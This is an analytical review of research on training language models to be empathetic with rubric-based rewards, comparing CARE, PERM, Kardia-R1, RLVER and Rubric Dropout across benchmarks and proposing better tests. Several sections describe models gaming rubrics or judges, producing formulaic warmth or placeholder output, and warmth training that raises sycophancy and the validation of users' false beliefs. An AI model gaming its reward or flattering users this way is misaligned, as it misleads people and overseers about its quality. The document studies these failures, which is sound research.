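In a blind test, 15 people with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 conversations and chose among replies from CARE (in its RLVER version), RLVER and MICA. Excluding ties, they chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%, a clear preference for CARE given that chance would be 33%. However, the raters saw only one new reply per conversation, and they weren't the people who needed support. They chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, although MICA scores far higher on SentientBench, which is a reason to trust the benchmark's large gaps less than the human result.

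### Whether the replies fit the person better

A higher score doesn't show that a model's replies vary with the case. Gunjal and colleagues, *Chasing the Tail*, and Yang and colleagues mainly report benchmark scores, win rates and agreement with preferences. Yang and colleagues' method also had the highest win rates after adjustment for length or style, so its advantage doesn't come only from longer or more heavily formatted answers. These adjustments don't rule out stock answers, though, because a stock answer can be short and plain.

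Fan and Yoon came closer to measuring fit. They asked a small model multiple-choice questions about the case and gave it only the trained model's response to work from. The small model's accuracy was 3 to 6 percentage points higher with responses from a model trained by their method than with responses from one trained the ordinary way, which suggests that their method's responses contained more of the relevant facts. But they had rewarded the trained model for doing well on such questions.

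Huang and colleagues measured variety directly, using the ten tactics from Zhan and colleagues' work on empathic conversations. MICA mostly paraphrased, but with CARE it used more questions, information, empowerment and reappraisal. The RLVER model shifted from paraphrasing and advice towards reappraisal. In both, the choice of tactics also varied more with the user's emotion.

That last result is the best evidence here that a finer rubric makes replies less formulaic, but it is limited because a model can use more kinds of tactic without choosing the right one. Zhan and colleagues' models became more repetitive when they put more tactics into every reply. A model could also learn one routine for sad users and another for angry ones. The two bereaved women, one estranged from her father and the other relieved after a long illness, might then still get the same reply.

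The generator may itself follow a routine. On average, it gave affective empathy the most weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtook it at around the eighth turn. Comforting first and interpreting later is often sensible, but a model that did this with everyone would be following a template. Huang and colleagues found that the weights depend on the user's emotion as well as the turn number.

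A swap test would measure fit more directly. Researchers would take two users whose situations differ in one important way, swap their replies, and ask raters which reply belongs to which user. If the raters couldn't tell, the replies would be formulaic even if they scored highly. Fan and Yoon already train on pairs of prompts that differ in a single fact, such as the patient's age, so they could run this test on medical answers with little extra work.

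### Who already has the concept

Suppose that CARE or a similar method passed the swap test. Someone who thinks empathy can't be itemized could still object:

1. A good rubric for this user says what an empathetic reply to her would do.
2. To write it, someone has to read her message and see what matters.
3. Seeing what matters, in case after case, is a large part of having the concept of empathy.
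4. So a good rubric for each case shows that its author can apply the concept, not that anyone has broken it into parts.

McDowell's insider could write a new list of criteria for every mourner and still have no single list that covers them all. For example, the criterion "acknowledges that other people's praise of him makes the speech harder", written for one mourner, would be useless or hurtful for most others.

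The methods fit this description fairly well, since each gets its knowledge of what a good answer is from something outside the rubric. CARE's generator learned from real supporters' replies and people's preferences. *Chasing the Tail* needs excellent answers from better models. In Yang and colleagues' method, the model that confirms a defect has to recognize it from the task and the answer, without seeing the rubric.

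Some results suggest that writing the criteria down also helps. Gunjal and colleagues tried rubrics that Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about as large as the one they were training, wrote without seeing a reference answer. Training on these rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 31.9%, against 23.9% for training on the judge's direct marks in a very similar experiment. The model that wrote the rubrics was small, so superior medical knowledge on its part is unlikely to explain the gain. More probably, separate criteria helped the judge use knowledge it already had. The result is limited to medicine, however, and the test favours rubric-trained models.

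The best reply to the objection is that CARE's generator works on conversations it has never seen. It is a fixed function from a conversation to a list, so if its lists are good, it has captured some pattern in what people need. Huang and colleagues tested this on 166 new pairs of replies. The rubric matched the human choice in 59.4% of pairs, contradicted it in 29.1% and tied on the rest. Excluding ties, it matched about 67% of the time, compared with 57% for the generator before training. The generator therefore learned something general, but it is far from reliable, and the sample is small.

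Most defenders of thick concepts can accept this reply, since they already think that insiders can learn the concept. A learnable pattern isn't a list, and nobody can check the generator's 8 billion parameters item by item. But anyone can read the rubric it writes for a particular conversation and say that it overlooks the brother or puts too much weight on advice. The decomposition is therefore partial, since it itemizes the scoring but not the reading of the case.

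To test how far the decomposition goes, researchers could replace the generator with a short table of rules, such as "for a sad user in the first few turns, give affective empathy 0.45". If models trained with the table did as well as those trained with the generator, explicit rules would have captured what the generator learned. CARE's ablations suggest that a table of weights alone would do much worse, so the table would also need rules for choosing criteria, which are much harder to write.

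In the other experiment, the judge would see the reply and the criteria but not the user's message. If its verdicts stayed as accurate, the criteria would contain all the understanding of the case that scoring needs. If accuracy fell sharply, the judge had been supplying some of that understanding itself. This seems quite likely with CARE, because its example criteria average about 100 words each, which leaves plenty of room for evaluative language.

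### What a plateau would show

Yang and colleagues varied the maximum number of repair rounds from zero to eight. For both rubric-writing models they tested this way, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while the rubrics hardly grew. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct, one model's rubrics went from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66. So the repairs mostly improved existing criteria rather than adding a special case for each new failure.

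Levelling off could mean that the rubric now captures the quality, that it has reached the limit of what any rubric can capture, or that the attacking model has run out of ideas. More than half of the prompts stopped early because three rounds in a row had produced no accepted repair, which fits all three explanations. Comparing different rubric writers helps to separate them. This table gives accuracy before and after repair, with the same judge applying every rubric:

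| Rubric writer | JudgeBench before | JudgeBench after | Chat-Hard before | Chat-Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 62.1% | 73.6% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.7% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.4% | 86.3% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5% | 87.5% | 74.3% | 80.5% |

On JudgeBench, final accuracy ranges from 65% to 88%. GPT-4.1's low result therefore can't reflect a limit on rubrics in general, since other models wrote much better ones for the same questions. On Chat-Hard, where the worse answer departs subtly from the user's instructions, all five rubric-writing models finish between 78% and 81%. We would expect a shared ceiling like that if rubrics could capture only part of the quality, but also if the shared judge were limiting accuracy or some of the benchmark's labels were wrong. And following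 instructions isn't a very thick quality, so even a real ceiling here would be weak evidence about empathy.

To interpret a plateau in empathy rubrics, researchers would need to know how well a judge does on the same pairs without a rubric. If careful human readers agreed with one another 95% of the time, but rubrics by five writers, applied by several judges, all stopped near 80%, the view that empathy resists decomposition would gain considerable support. If the rubrics reached the human level, that would instead support the view that the plateau came from faulty rubrics.

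Even a curve that reached the human level would show only that someone can write a good list for each prompt, not that there is a general list. To test for a general list, researchers could write rubrics for 1,000 bereaved users, merge equivalent criteria, and count how many new ones each additional user requires. If the total levelled off at around 60, and a few rules predicted which criteria apply to whom, they would have decomposed empathy towards the bereaved. If the thousandth user still needed as many new criteria as the hundredth, the lists would record separate judgements, much as McDowell's followers would expect.

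## Whether trained warmth survives reworded, hidden and independent criteria

If training has made a model empathetic, its replies should seem empathetic to someone who has never seen the training rubric. If it has only learned to satisfy the rubric, its advantage should shrink when researchers change the wording of the criteria, the criteria themselves or the judge. Each change tests for a different fault.

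### What each change isolates

Rewording means replacing a criterion with another that has the same meaning. The model in training can learn which phrases lead the judge to pass a criterion, even though it usually doesn't see the criteria, and which phrases pass may depend on how the criterion is worded. A judge that accepts "I'm here whenever you want to talk" as inviting the user "to say more" might reject it if the criterion asked whether the reply "draws the user out". A large drop in scores after rewording suggests that the replies were matching surface cues.

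Hidden criteria, such as the physicians' held-out criteria for medical answers, test whether the training criteria covered the intended quality. An independent judge applies the original criteria, so a drop in score suggests that the model learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes.

The stock reply to the bereaved daughter would still score well if the criteria were reworded or a new judge applied them. It acknowledges her loss and names feelings, so a careful judge would give it full marks under almost any wording. It would fail only on a hidden criterion, such as one about the eulogy. A high score under a new wording and a new judge is therefore weak evidence of empathy.

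Hidden criteria may also be harder than the training criteria for every model, so the useful comparison is between gains. If $T$ and $U$ are the trained and untrained models' scores on the original test, and $T'$ and $U'$ their scores on the changed one, the share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{T' - U'}{T - U}$$

Suppose training raises a model's score from 40 to 90 on the original criteria and from 30 to 35 on the hidden ones. The gain on the hidden criteria is then 10% of the gain on the original ones. This percentage is informative only if the two scales are comparable and neither the untrained nor the trained model scores close to the maximum.

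### How PERM, Kardia-R1 and RLVER reward empathy

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, have the model write an analysis of the user's feelings before it replies. GPT-4o-mini then gives three scores. "Resonation" is how well the analysis identifies the emotion, its cause and the need behind it. "Expression" is how well the reply conveys that understanding, and "reception" is how the user would probably feel on reading it. The reward combines them with a harmonic mean:

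$$r = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}$$

Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 give a reward of 0.5 rather than their ordinary average of 0.75, so a pleasant tone can't fully make up for misreading the situation. A separate "bystander" score lowers the reward for repetition, padding and flattery. The expression rubric describes phrases like "I know how you feel" as weak.

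*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a much cruder reward. The model has to produce four tagged parts: its understanding of the user, its reasoning, an emotion label and a reply. A third of the reward is for using the tags correctly, a third is for choosing the right label, and a third comes from a judge's marks for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety. If those five marks count equally, the empathy mark contributes one fifteenth of the reward.

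*RLVER* (2025) bases its reward on the emotions of a user played by a language model rather than on a list. The trained model matched much larger commercial models on SentientBench.

### Scores on other benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested all three methods against the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while evaluating their own method, CARE. The table gives each trained model's score minus the untrained model's, averaged over three runs.

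| Judge and method | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro: PERM | +0.4 | +6.5 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro: Kardia-R1 | +16.3 | −13.8 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro: RLVER | +37.4 | +1.7 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: PERM | +1.7 | +3.7 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: Kardia-R1 | +19.1 | −19.5 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: RLVER | +45.6 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.5: PERM | −4.6 | +2.8 | −5.7 |
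| GPT-5.5: Kardia-R1 | +31.6 | −8.0 | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.5: RLVER | +33.0 | −0.1 | −3.8 |

Kardia-R1 has the most uneven results. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, it rises from 9.1 to 25.5 on SentientBench but falls from 42.5 to 28.8 on EQBench3. Scores from the other two judges move in the same directions, so the quirks of one judge don't explain the fall.

EQBench3's separate scores suggest that the fall reflects formulaic warmth. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, warmth barely changed (9.4 before training and 9.6 after), while depth of insight dropped from 9.4 to 6.0. Gemini's scores show the same pattern, with insight falling from about 10 to 4.5. With GPT-5.5 as judge, warmth also fell, but less than insight did.

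One reason to be careful with this result is that Huang and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own method, so they had no incentive to get the best out of Kardia-R1. The tagged format may also have lowered its score. If the judges saw only the final reply, they couldn't credit any insight in the earlier parts, and if they saw everything, the tags may have looked strange. A model trained to comfort someone in four fixed parts may also do badly on EQBench3's transcript-analysis tasks. Scoring the full output and the final reply separately would show how much the format matters.

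The rubric reward may not have caused the change in behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues trained the model to imitate conversations written by GPT-4o. On their own test, imitation raised its empathy score from 2.59 to 3.74, and reinforcement learning added only 0.05. So most of the change probably came before the rubric reward. Rubrics could still have contributed, since GPT-4o had revised its replies up to five times until they passed one. Running the imitation-only model on EQBench3 would separate the effects of the two stages.

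RLVER makes large gains on SentientBench, but that benchmark comes from the same work on simulated users that supplied RLVER's training reward, so the gains are not evidence of transfer. On EQBench3, its gains are within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also found only a small gain, from 60.1 to 61.8, when they tested the released RLVER model on EQBench3. So gains from training can fail to transfer even when the reward doesn't break empathy into separate items.

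PERM's strongest results were on EQBench3. It raised the score from 60.1 to 66.6 in Wang and colleagues' test, and it also improved scores under all three of Huang and colleagues' judges. It also beat a model that scored 62.3 after training on a general-purpose reward model, which gives one overall score. This is some evidence against the view that holistic rewards teach empathy better than lists do, although that reward model wasn't designed for empathy. PERM's results on SentientBench and EMPA were mixed.

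EQBench3's criteria also partly overlap with PERM's. Wang and colleagues sort the benchmark's dimensions under headings such as "inner resonation" and "expression style", which closely match two of PERM's rewards. Both EQBench3 and PERM also penalize replies that sound like a template. The gain suggests that PERM's training carries over to new scenarios, but it is weaker evidence about aspects of empathy that PERM's rubric omits.

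Grading the model's understanding of the user (the resonation reward) contributed far more to the gain than grading its manner (the expression reward). Removing the resonation reward lowered the score from 66.6 to 62.3, while removing the expression reward lowered it only to 66.2. Removing the bystander penalty raised warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 but lowered the overall score to 64.9, and Wang and colleagues describe the resulting replies as fawning.

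Rewarding deeper analysis can also produce formulaic replies. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a mother writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The PERM model's reply describes such moments as "a little bittersweet" and says she deserves this peace. Wang and colleagues think the model recognized her hidden exhaustion, which they infer from the scenario's description of a "rare quiet moment". But she didn't say she was tired, and another reader might think the model read sadness into a happy message. If it did this with every contented parent, it would be following a formula that PERM's judge might score highly.

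### Hiding part of the rubric during training

*Rubric Dropout* tests whether models rely less on shortcuts when the reward keeps changing. At each training step, the method ignores a random subset of the prompt's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. It ignores the same criteria for every response to a prompt in that step, so the scores remain comparable.

On average, this doesn't change which responses score above their group, but it makes some advantages less reliable. In a simplified version where each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance of a response's advantage, before the usual normalization, is

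$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the response's verdict on it differs from the group's average. Compare a response that leads by 1 point on a single criterion with one that leads by 0.1 on each of ten. Their average advantages are equal, but at $f = 0.5$ the first has a variance of 0.25 and the second 0.025. The hope is that training will learn less readily from the noisier advantage. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

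The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to unfamiliar questions from other benchmarks, whose criteria didn't appear in the training rubrics. These are the results for the largest model, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medical: best score | Medical: late average | Science: best score | Science: late average |
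|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly reduced the later decline. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The model scored about the same on its training rubrics in every condition. Without dropout, the late science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

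The medical gains may be partly luck. Most settings had only one training run, but the 4-billion-parameter model had two medical runs with half the criteria dropped. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The 7-point science gain is harder to attribute to this kind of variation.

Since the criteria and the judge stayed the same, the improvement suggests that optimizing against a fixed target caused part of the decline. But most of the decline remained. At 60% dropout, the medical score fell to 27.7, slightly below the score from ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

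For the bereavement rubric, dropout would not fix the missing eulogy. Hiding criteria for a training step makes it harder for a model to specialize in a few of them, but it can't reward anything the rubric's author left out. The rubric has five criteria, and the method always keeps at least three. The stock reply meets all five, so it wins on nine of the ten possible sets of three and ties on the other.

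In the paper's main comparisons, dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately. When two criteria state the same requirement, dropping only one leaves the other to reward the same behaviour. This also matters for tests of transfer, because a "hidden" criterion may restate a training criterion.

### Warm models and false beliefs

The tests so far measure whether a model still scores well on a trait such as empathy. A model can also stay warm but become worse in other ways. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 message pairs from real conversations with language models and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies.

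Training made the models warmer, as measured by how much more likely a reply's text was after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said", according to GPT-2, an older language model. Error rates on factual and medical questions also rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The difference between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without personal context.

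Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, to check whether training in general caused the errors. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but a difference of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. The warm models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed the same, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain their errors.

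The latest version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). The *Nature* title is worded more cautiously, with such training said only to be something that "can reduce accuracy". Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) summarize the results as up to 30% less accuracy and a 40% higher chance of validating false beliefs. The 30% figure is a maximum, well above the average in the preprint. The five models date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models may be quite different.

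In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), models learned a friendly style by imitation, with no rubric or reward, so neither itemizing empathy nor optimizing a score can explain their loss of accuracy. They applied that style where it did harm. For example, most models reject the myth that coughing prevents a heart attack, while a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

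A warm reply with a medical error can still be empathetic if empathy only means conveying that you understand someone's feelings. But if it also includes concern for what happens to them, letting a grieving person believe something dangerous is a serious failure of empathy, and the hidden criteria should include accuracy when users are sad and mistaken.

### A test with reworded criteria and real recipients

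The people who judged these models' empathy read replies addressed to someone else. Wang and colleagues had 68 people compare replies to written scenarios. On EQBench3 scenarios, the raters preferred PERM to the untrained model for empathy about 69% of the time. On scenarios like those in training, PERM only tied with the general-purpose reward model. Yuan and colleagues used three psychology experts as judges. The main comparisons in these papers also change the benchmark or the judge, but they don't isolate the effect of how the criteria are worded.

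A better experiment would start with two copies of a model, one untrained and one trained on an empathy rubric. Researchers would collect both copies' replies to the same new messages and score them in four ways:

1. with the original rubric and training judge;
2. with several rewordings of each criterion, which people have checked for the same meaning;
3. with the original rubric and judges from other model families, checked against human verdicts;
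4. with criteria written by people who have been in similar situations and haven't seen the rubric or the replies.

If training raised the score by 40 points under the original rubric, 38 under the rewordings, 35 under the other judges and 5 under the new criteria, the main problem would be coverage. If the gain were only 5 points under the rewordings, there would be little reason to discuss coverage before fixing the judge.

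For the human part, volunteers would discuss a current difficulty of their own, such as a conflict at work, with one copy chosen at random. Recent bereavements are better avoided at first, because one copy may respond to them badly. Volunteers should have several conversations, so that any template has time to show. Afterwards, and again a week later, they would say whether the replies had dealt with what was troubling them. Other people would check the replies for errors and bad advice, because users can like a flawed model, as some did the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

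### What transfer can and can't show

All three readings can explain failure on hidden criteria, so Kardia-R1's poor transfer doesn't show that empathy resists itemizing. Its reward mostly concerned tags and labels, which may be enough to explain the failure, and Huang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the intermediate versions needed to test the optimization reading. RLVER's results on EQBench3 also weaken the inference, because its reward had no list that could explain them. A defender of the undecomposability reading would need evidence that well-made rubrics fail even early in training, while a holistic reward succeeds with the same model and the same hidden criteria.

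Success is easier to misread, because hidden criteria can overlap with the training criteria. If eight of ten hidden criteria restate training criteria in other words, a model that meets only those eight scores 80% without having learned anything beyond the original list. Researchers could look for this overlap by grouping similar criteria by their text, as *Rubric Dropout* does. They would also have to check for criteria that sound different but reward the same stock phrase. One simple check is to score the two replies to the bereaved daughter against the hidden criteria before any training. If the criteria favour the stock reply, a model's success on them is little evidence that it has learned empathy.

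When Wang and colleagues applied PERM to a newer model, Qwen3-4B, its EQBench3 score rose from 83.1 to 85.7. Only the 2.6-point gain is evidence about the rubric, because the model already had the rest of its score before training.

If a large gain carried over to independent criteria, it would count against the claim that no list of criteria is robust. It would count less against the claim that thick concepts resist decomposition if the training criteria left much of the evaluation to the judge. PERM's judge has to decide whether a reply meets the user's "underlying psychological needs", so even a clear success for PERM wouldn't show that criteria that leave less to the judge could teach the same thing.
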